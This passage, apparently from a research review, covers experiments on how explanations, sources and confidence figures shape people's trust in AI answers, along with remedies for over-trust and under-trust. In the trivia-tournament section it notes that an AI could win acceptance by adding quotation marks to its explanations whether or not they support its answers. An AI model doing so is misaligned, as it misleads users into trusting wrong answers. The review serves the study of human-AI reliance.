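Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. This is the pattern expected from the verifiability argument, although people given sources were still poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

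Which display is best depends on how reliable the AI is. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If all errors matter equally, adding the explanation is worthwhile when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. But with an AI that is right 80% of the time, people would do better still by accepting every answer, because none of the displays in this experiment let them tell right answers from wrong ones well enough.

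Average confidence would have been a poor guide to these differences. On wrong answers it rose from 4.92 out of 7 with no evidence to 5.47 with an explanation, 5.43 with sources and 5.61 with both. The share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% with no evidence to 26% with both.

### What happened when people opened the sources

Participants opened at least one source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Participants opened slightly fewer sources when an explanation was present, though that difference could be due to chance.

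| Participants' accuracy | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources available | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources available but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a source did best, but they also spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08). They may have been more careful to begin with, so the table doesn't show how much the sources helped. People who opened nothing also did slightly better on wrong answers when sources were available, and checking the sources can't be the reason.

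After opening a source, people still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Opening a page is only the first step in checking a claim. For the question about Brazil, two of the three sources beside the correct answer covered only Brazil, so someone who opened one of them might still have lacked the continent's population.

People could sometimes check an answer using the explanation itself. Theta's wrong answer to the Brazil question gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, a share of about half, not two thirds. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

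This comparison rests on three questions, and the researchers did not insert the contradictions themselves, so the questions may have differed in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also reject a right answer because its explanation contained one.

Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. Participants found the right answer on 11 occasions when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and on seven of those they had checked sources. Follow-up prompts, such as a request for a step-by-step explanation, helped less. When participants repeated the tasks with these prompts, they changed their answer in only three of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Many of them also took the explanations as a rough account of how ChatGPT had reached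 its answers, though nothing guarantees that they are.

### Documents on the same screen

People may ignore sources because following a link takes effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the documents one click away, on the page where people made their decisions. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents in closed boxes. The researchers removed the publishers' names and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable.

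The model was right about half of the claims. Participants had five minutes for each one and chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Warren and colleagues divided them into three groups:

- **Verdict explanation:** 69 people saw passages from the documents and the reasons they supported the verdict. For a claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, the explanation quoted a document stating that a well-placed one could do so within three years.
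- **Uncertainty explanation:** 70 people saw which passages agreed or conflicted with the claim, and how each had raised or lowered the AI's certainty.
- **No explanation:** 69 people saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty figure.

Overall, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The values of *d′* below come from each group's average rates.

| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
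|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| *d′* | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Usefulness of explanation (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |

The explanations did not measurably change discrimination or how often people used the AI's verdicts. Yet participants rated verdict explanations significantly more useful than the repeated verdict.

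Participants were much less likely to open both documents for every claim if they had an explanation. Across all groups, 64% did so, and only three people never opened any. The explanations quoted the documents, so they may have replaced some of the reading and saved time without making decisions worse. But someone who hasn't opened a document can't see that an explanation has misquoted it or left out an important passage.

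The certainty figure had a stronger effect than the explanations, although it carried no information. The researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. They reported relying on the figure in only 31% of their decisions and on the documents in 68%.

Some participants also judged the documents by superficial features. They couldn't see who had published a document, so they looked for clues in its language and format. Some found documents with statistics more credible, though a made-up statistic would have the same appeal.

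### What the experiment with documents can't show

Warren and colleagues gave every group the documents, so they did not isolate the documents' effect on participants' discrimination. The participants' *d′* of about 1 is far better than anything in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the two experiments used different questions, and Kim and colleagues chose theirs because people tended to get them wrong. To measure what the documents contributed, an evaluator would need a group that saw only the AI's verdict, and ideally another with placebo documents.

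The figures are also harder to interpret because participants chose between using a verdict and doing more research. Someone who asks for more research on a right verdict has not rejected it, and may want a third document before publishing. Participants lost nothing by asking for more research, which probably made them more cautious than a journalist close to a deadline. The acceptance rates therefore aren't directly comparable with those from experiments where people had to choose an answer.

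Warren and colleagues had a good reason for this choice. In an early version, they asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. Their first three testers concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. People who have time to read all the evidence may not need the AI's verdict.

The experiment used only eight claims, four of them with wrong verdicts, so one unusual claim could have had a large effect. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the experiment as a chapter, so that chapter is not independent support.

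### Explanations that cite specific evidence

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a tournament in which 23 experienced trivia players who wanted to win competed in teams with help from 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence figure and an explanation. The team could then change its answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

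The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have given 77.6%, so the players also contributed to the result.

When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, one AI agreed with a team's original answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence but cited the wording of the question in its explanation. The team preferred the answer with the citation, switched to it, and was right. Checking the citation took very little effort because the players already had the question in front of them.

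The researchers also examined how well each of 57 features of the explanations predicted whether the AI was right and whether players would choose its answer. The percentages show how often each feature, used alone, predicted correctly.

| What predicted that the AI was right | | What predicted that players chose its answer | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the question | 76% | Quotation marks | 70% |
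| Citing specific clues as evidence | 74% | Similar meaning to the question | 66% |
| Coherent reasoning | 72% | Words shared with the question | 63% |

Citing specific clues was the only feature of explanations that was among the strongest predictors of both whether players accepted an answer and whether it was right. Players tended to accept answers whose explanations contained quotation marks, but the marks were a weak sign that the answer was right. An AI could therefore gain acceptance by putting quotation marks in its explanations, whether or not the quotations supported its answers.

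These findings are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign different explanations to the same answer. An AI may, for example, cite clues more clearly when a question is easy. Another AI model, GPT-4o, rated features such as coherence, and its ratings may differ from a person's. Explanations also decided few choices. Of 307 changed answers where players could not simply follow two AIs that agreed, 75% were based mainly on the players' own knowledge and about 10%, or roughly 30, mainly on an explanation.

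Agreement strongly influenced the teams, sometimes for the worse. In 31 cases, a team's original answer was wrong, one AI made the same mistake and the other gave the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the team did not adopt the right answer. As on the Royal Majesty, a second source that repeats an error can look like confirmation.

### Which properties improve discrimination

A display can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if its content differs visibly between the two. The explanations that Kim and colleagues tested did not meet this condition, since readers rated them equally good whether the answer was right or wrong. Random citations also fail because they look the same as relevant ones until someone opens them.

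| Property of the display | Likely effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent explanation that users can't check | Raises acceptance of right and wrong answers | Good: large experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, with book reviews as an exception |
| Accurate, relevant sources | Improve discrimination | Moderate: one randomised experiment, with a small effect |
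| Visible contradiction in an explanation | Lowers acceptance of wrong answers | Weak: three questions, and no test with right answers |
| Explanation added to documents on the same screen | Reduces reading, with no clear change in discrimination | Moderate: one randomised experiment with eight claims |
| Explanation that cites clues users can see | May help people abandon wrong answers | Weak: correlations from one tournament |
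| Quotation marks, statistics or similar wording | Can attract trust without showing that an answer is right | Weak: correlations and participants' comments |

The verifiability argument fits most of these results, but evidence that would settle a question doesn't help people who don't look at it. Many people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues did look and still accepted a wrong answer. To check a claim, people have to open the page, find the relevant passage and work out what it implies. For the claim about the city's population, showing the two census figures beside the verdict would remove most of that work, while linking to the statistics office's home page would remove very little.

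Sources also help only if they are sound. Kim and colleagues used real and mostly accurate pages, and they warn that poor sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. A user who carefully checks an answer against a false document will become more confident in the error.

Developers who polish explanations to please readers may make it harder for users to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues note that companies often train language models on people's preferences, and that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. If that training removes contradictions from the text without correcting the answers, users will lose one of the few clues that helped them. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions instead. That would need its own test, because highlighting a contradiction beside a right answer could lead people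 to reject the answer.

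## Finding and correcting over-trust and under-trust

When people make poor decisions with an aid, they may trust it too much, trust it too little, or be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An evaluator needs to know which, because fixing one problem can make another worse.

### Reading the acceptance rates

Over-trust and under-trust produce different patterns in how often users accept right and wrong answers. The figures below are invented and assume an aid that is right 75% of the time.

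| Problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy users expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Under-trust | 40% | 15% | 50% |
| Poor discrimination | 65% | 60% | 75% for every answer |
| None of these | 90% | 25% | 75% on average, but higher for right answers than wrong ones |

Over-trust raises both acceptance rates, and under-trust lowers both. Poor discrimination brings the two rates close together, whether they are high or low, so it can occur with either over-trust or under-trust. The last column matters because acceptance has other causes. A user close to a deadline may accept nearly everything without trusting the aid, and a user who is far less accurate than the aid may be wise to accept nearly everything.

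One person can over-trust and under-trust the same aid. In the earlier example with 100 disagreements, the user accepted 80% of the aid's answers about dates and 80% of those about causes. The aid was right in 90% of the disagreements about dates but only 25% of those about causes. The user therefore accepted too few answers about dates, a sign of under-trust, and too many about causes, a sign of over-trust.

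The combined rates, 80% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones, reveal only one problem, which is poor discrimination. To find the other two, the evaluator has to calculate the rates separately for each kind of case.

### What leads people to over-trust an aid

Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own judgement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

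Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed that wrong advice can make people's decisions much worse. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates to replace. A simulated AI was right about three-quarters of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the correct ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. People working without the AI found the right ingredient in 49% of those meals, compared with 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation.

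Complacency is failing to keep watching an aid that has worked well so far. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports an experiment in which people flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began, when its accuracy fell to 50%. Manual inspection remained right more than 80% of the time.

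The storm was visible and audible, and an indicator on the screen showed the drop in reliability. Even so, the 28 people who received no other warning chose manual inspection only 22% of the time during the storm, up from 15% before it, which was not a significant increase. Their accuracy fell from 86% to 60%. Complacency may not fully explain why they chose manual inspection so rarely, because it took longer and participants had a time limit.

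The effort of checking an AI's answer itself affects over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers when the maze was larger. In another of their studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, which suggests that over-reliance is not a fixed bias.

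Fluent answers also cause over-trust. Readers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues thought the AI's explanations were equally good whether its answer was right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI help gave people a strong sense of understanding, though they learned the least.

An aid can still persuade people after they have seen evidence that it is bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback relied less on an unhelpful chatbot than on a helpful one. But the unhelpful chatbot still changed people's minds 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer. Fixed written hints produced the same pattern as open-ended conversation, so conversational skill can't be the only reason people were persuaded.

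### What leads people to under-trust an aid

Seeing an aid make a mistake can make people less willing to use it, even when they make bigger mistakes themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed this in five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*. In one, 361 people used details from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same details.

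One group of participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. A second group made 15 predictions and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and a control group did neither. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

People who had seen the model's results were significantly less likely to choose it, although it outperformed people in all five studies. Across the studies, participants who saw both the model's results and a person's were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only its results. People who saw only their own, larger errors did not become significantly less confident in themselves.

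Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion". They found it again when people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task on which the model's errors were about half the size of people's.

The loss of confidence was partly reasonable. In the first MBA study, a prediction earned $1 if it came within five percentiles of the student's true rank. The model would have earned an average of $1.78 from ten predictions, so it succeeded less than one time in five, and participants may have expected better. They went wrong in comparing the model with themselves, because their own predictions would have earned only $1.38. If people learn about an aid's weaknesses but overlook their own, their trust in the aid can become more accurate while their decisions about when to rely on it get worse.

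*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the opposite, that people favour algorithmic judgement over human judgement. The two findings are compatible if aversion begins when people see an algorithm make errors. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who had not seen the model's results were more confident in it than in human forecasts.

False alarms can cause under-trust even when an aid is very accurate overall. Suppose an aid checks 1,000 scans, of which 20 show a tumour. It flags 18 of the tumours and also 49 of the 980 healthy scans, so almost three in four of its alarms are false. A doctor who notices this may start to ignore the alarms, and would miss the 18 flagged tumours by ignoring them all. The doctor may also stop trusting the aid when it finds nothing, although 931 of the 933 scans it clears are healthy.

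It is less clear how strongly false alarms affect trust compared with other errors. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez observed that earlier researchers had mainly studied an aid's overall error rate, had only suggested how false alarms and misses might affect people, and had almost completely ignored when the errors occurred.

Strong self-confidence also leads people to reject good advice. In another study by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants earned money if a prediction came within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the others had. The easier target raised their confidence in their own predictions, which averaged 3.20 out of 5 compared with 2.67 among the others, but it did not make their predictions better than the model's. Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups. Participants with the easier target were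 less likely to choose the model, and the difference in self-confidence statistically accounted for this.

### When curing under-trust causes over-trust

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tried to remedy algorithm aversion by telling people why an aid makes mistakes. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err.

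Learning the reason made the students trust and rely on the aid more, even when its performance did not justify this. The explanation that corrected under-trust in a good aid therefore also produced over-trust in a poor one.

We would expect this from a reason that makes errors seem understandable without showing which answers are wrong. In a hypothetical case, users are right 75% of the time alone, and an explanation raises their acceptance of the aid's answers from 40% to 80%, whether those answers are right or wrong. Correct decisions then rise from 81 to 87 per 100 if the aid is right 90% of the time, but fall from 69 to 63 if it is right 60% of the time.

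A more specific explanation might avoid the problem. If users learned that an aid flags shadows as people, they could doubt its alarms on slides with deep shadows and accept the rest. To check for this effect, an evaluator should test the explanation with both a good and a poor version of the aid, and compare how often users accept right and wrong answers.

Giving people some control over an algorithm's forecasts is another remedy for under-trust. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts slightly. A tight limit on changes prevents users from making good forecasts much worse, but also from fully correcting very bad ones.

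### Doctors whose trust was too high or too low

Trust can rise and fall within a single session. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured it after every case. Doctors diagnosed 30 simulated patients, choosing from four possible diagnoses for each. They first made a diagnosis alone, then saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence figure, and could change their answer. After learning the correct diagnosis, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, and the doctors alone were right 74% of the time.

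When the AI gave a wrong diagnosis that differed from the doctor's, doctors switched to it 26% of the time if their trust in the AI was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, doctors kept their own wrong diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise.

These differences don't prove that trust caused the errors. The groups of cases came partly from different doctors, and a doctor who often rejects advice might also report low trust. But the ratings came before each decision, which makes them more informative than a questionnaire at the end.

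Srinivasan and Thomason then tested displays that changed with the user's trust. When trust was below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong. They tested these displays with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions.

| Display | When it appeared | Fall in the targeted error | Improvement in accuracy |
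|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Trust below 5 | 13% to 31% fewer right answers rejected | 10% to 19% |
| Counter-explanation | Trust above 8 | 10% to 23% fewer wrong answers accepted | 8% to 20% |

The ranges cover three versions of the experiment and only the moments when trust was low or high. The sum of the two error rates also fell, so users did not simply exchange one error for the other. Showing an explanation every time worked less well, and showing supporting explanations every time made the doctors less accurate. Using both displays, each at its own level of trust, gave the best overall results.

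The displays also worked with a real language model, LLaMA 3.1, on the science questions. The share of wrong answers accepted at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and the share of right answers rejected at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.

The benefits may be smaller in practice. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. The supporting explanation came with a 15-second wait, which may have contributed to its effect. The displays could also change how often people reached low or high trust, so the moments compared may have differed.

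A bigger obstacle is that the system needed each user's trust level as an input. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from each session's history, their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with what users reported, and every method was poor at detecting very low or very high trust. The display also responded to the level of trust without accounting for whether it was justified. A trust rating of 9 may be sensible if the aid is much better than the user, and a counter-explanation could then do harm.

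### Making people decide first or wait

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps in their experiment with meals. Some participants had to choose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. The table compares these participants with people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

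| | Suggestion shown immediately | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was right | About 72% | About 67% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% |

The figures for meals the AI got right are calculated from the other accuracy figures. Per 100 meals, the forcing steps added about five correct choices where the AI was wrong and removed about four where it was right. The five-point fall in accuracy on meals the AI got right is too small to be certain of, but Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that the forcing steps reduced reliance on correct suggestions. An evaluator who measured only over-reliance would have called the forcing steps a clear success.

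Participants found the system more complex with a forcing step, and those who enjoy demanding thought seemed to gain more from it. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. Spillner and colleagues found that people who gave their own answer first accepted more wrong predictions. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions worsened automation bias.

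A pause may work better if it is used only when trust is high. When people's trust was above 8, Srinivasan and Thomason made them wait ten seconds before deciding. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy on the science questions. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. People who already doubt an aid probably need evidence for its answer more than extra time.

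### Making answers easier to check

Making an AI's answers easier to check can reduce over-trust without making people suspicious of everything. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by highlighting the AI's proposed path through a maze. The highlighting had no clear effect on acceptance of wrong answers in small and medium mazes. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced acceptance of wrong answers and raised overall accuracy. The gain in accuracy shows that people did not cancel the benefit by rejecting too many right answers.

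The form of the explanation made a large difference. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same path, but people had to trace it themselves, and the directions did no better than the AI's answer alone. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

That result is hard to reproduce elsewhere because every wrong path in the experiment crossed a wall, and the researchers knew where. A system that could detect its own errors that precisely could withhold the answer instead of colouring it. Highlighting the path is closer to what a real display can do, such as highlighting the sentence in a document that confirms or contradicts a claim.

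### Prompts that appear when trust seems wrong

Okamura and Yamada argue that people who over-trust an aid may need a new trigger to reconsider, because they won't discover their mistake while they keep doing the same thing. Their drone system showed users a prompt if, at two or more of three checkpoints, they chose automatic inspection when manual inspection would have been more accurate.

The prompt "This choice might not be a good idea" had larger effects than a warning triangle, a falling tone or a cartoon face. During the storm, people who saw it chose manual inspection 63% of the time, compared with 22% for people who saw no prompt. They were also better at telling whether a pothole was present during the storm, with a *d′* of 0.92 compared with 0.38. Accuracy was 72% with the sentence and 60% without a prompt, but it did not differ significantly across the five groups.

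These results include only 116 of the 194 people who started, mostly because the others flew the drone off course. Measurements also ended during the storm, so the experiment can't show whether people would have returned to automatic inspection in good weather. If they hadn't, the prompt would have replaced over-trust with under-trust. In a separate experiment with 70 people, Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, found that a simple prompt helped correct both over-trust and under-trust.

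Prompts of this kind save users from constantly watching an indicator, which can add to their workload, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. But the system has to identify when the user would do better than the aid. Okamura and Yamada knew this in advance because they controlled the weather in their experiment. A fact-checking aid would have to estimate it, and a wrong estimate would push people away from right answers.

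*CRiDiT* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Participants did not revise their trust on 16 of the 25 occasions when an AI's performance got worse. A fixed warning that appeared at every detected problem had almost no observable effect on its own. The researchers chose when to issue prompts instead of assigning them at random, so the test can't show how much the prompts helped.

### Teaching people about the aid's errors

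Training can correct both over-trust and under-trust if it shows people where an aid succeeds as well as where it fails, as feedback after each answer does. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people learned to correct for confidence figures that were too high or too low. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people with feedback adjusted how much they relied on a chatbot according to how reliable it was.

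However, the adjustment was incomplete and depended on self-confidence. Reliance on the unhelpful chatbot fell to about chance level (21%) only among people who had been very confident in their own answer. The people least able to judge an answer on their own were therefore still the easiest to mislead.

A general introduction to an aid's limits takes less work than feedback but seems less effective. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, the choice of introduction had only a small effect on people's trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) lists such introductions among the usual remedies and warns that none of these remedies is certain to work. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than earlier teaching about bias did.

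The results of Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that users in such training should practise on real right and wrong answers of each kind and learn which were which, instead of only hearing why the aid sometimes fails.

### When errors become rare

People learn about an aid's errors more slowly as the aid improves. If an aid is wrong one time in five, a user needs 14 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If it is wrong one time in 100, the user needs 299. At that same error rate, a user who checks one answer in ten and notices errors only by checking needs about 3,000. Learning which kinds of question cause the errors would take far longer.

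Chance can also give users of the same aid opposite impressions. If an aid is wrong one time in 100, about one user in ten will see an error in the first ten answers and may become averse to a very good aid, while the rest will have no evidence that it ever fails. Practice cases can include more errors than normal use, but users need to be told this or they will overestimate how often the aid fails.

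General caution also does more harm when errors are rare. Suppose that a forcing step makes people reject an extra 50% of wrong answers and an extra 5% of right ones, and that people working alone get half of the rejected questions right.

| Aid's accuracy | Extra wrong answers rejected per 1,000 | Extra right answers rejected per 1,000 | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 30 more |
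| 99% | 5 | About 50 | 22 fewer |

With the better aid, the same step is worthwhile only if each mistake it prevents matters about ten times as much as each one it causes. That may be true of missed cancers but not of bad film recommendations. A ten-second pause before each of 1,000 answers also takes almost three hours in total, or 33 minutes for each wrong answer rejected.

The results of Buçinca and colleagues suggest the same thing. If people behaved as they did in that experiment, the forcing steps would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, people would make about four fewer correct decisions per 100 with the forcing steps than without them.

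A warning that appears only beside doubtful answers avoids much of this drawback, but it must very rarely appear beside right ones. Suppose it appears beside 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, 180 of every 220 warnings are justified. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, about 50 of every 59 are false alarms, and users may learn to ignore all the warnings. The warning would have to appear beside fewer than 1% of the second aid's right answers for even half the warnings to be justified.

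## Checking the display in professional and public use

A laboratory test measures how people use a display for an hour or so, on cases that the evaluator chose. At work, people may use the same display for years. They often know more about their cases than test participants do, and their mistakes can injure a patient or end a career. Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors' trust in an aid can shift within a single session, and at work that trust has far more time to become habitual. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become automatic after many false alarms.

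When a developer replaces the model underlying an aid, as Google did with its search summaries, earlier test results may no longer apply. Many errors go unreported because a journalist who accepts a wrong verdict usually hasn't noticed that it is wrong, so an evaluator who relies on complaints will learn mostly about errors that someone caught.

### Professionals given wrong advice

In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The suggested ratings for the first ten images were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When wrong suggestions followed, the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the study's figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

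Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that false AI marks don't affect experts.

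Newer trials have tested advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

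Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone took it.

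Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light beside each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these ratings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

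That is encouraging, because it is a randomised test of an evidence display with working physicians. But a single score for all six cases doesn't separate responses to right and wrong advice. With errors in half the cases, even a display that made physicians suspicious of all advice might have raised their scores. The errors were also easier for the traffic light to flag than they would be in practice, because the researchers planted them and there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. Those models may well make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green beside a wrong answer.

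### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an aid they built that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

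Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases and had agreed with the physician's right answer in the other six. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Abandoned their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
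|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Physicians had good reason to give weight to apparent support. On questions where most physicians thought that at least one citation supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the other questions. But when a passage on the right disease or drug seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer about two times in three, even though they had examined every citation and the researchers had highlighted the relevant sentences.

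These figures don't prove that apparent support caused the switches. Physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have read the citations generously. Only 48 decisions involved a physician who was right and an aid that was wrong, and no group saw CORA's answers without citations.

The physicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by the false reliance that the study's title emphasises. They failed to adopt CORA's right answer in 61 cases and abandoned their own right answer for a wrong one in 17. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the cases, so physicians who accepted everything would have scored about five points higher than these did. A display that only made them more suspicious would probably have lowered their accuracy.

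### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have plenty of data on rejected advice, because prescribing software can record every alert that a doctor overrides. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the warnings.

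Overriding an alert can be the right decision, since the patient may already have taken both drugs safely for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of various alerts. Depending on the study, expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. One of these, a study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, shows that the override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. The last column is calculated from the other two.

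| Subject of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Unjustified overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
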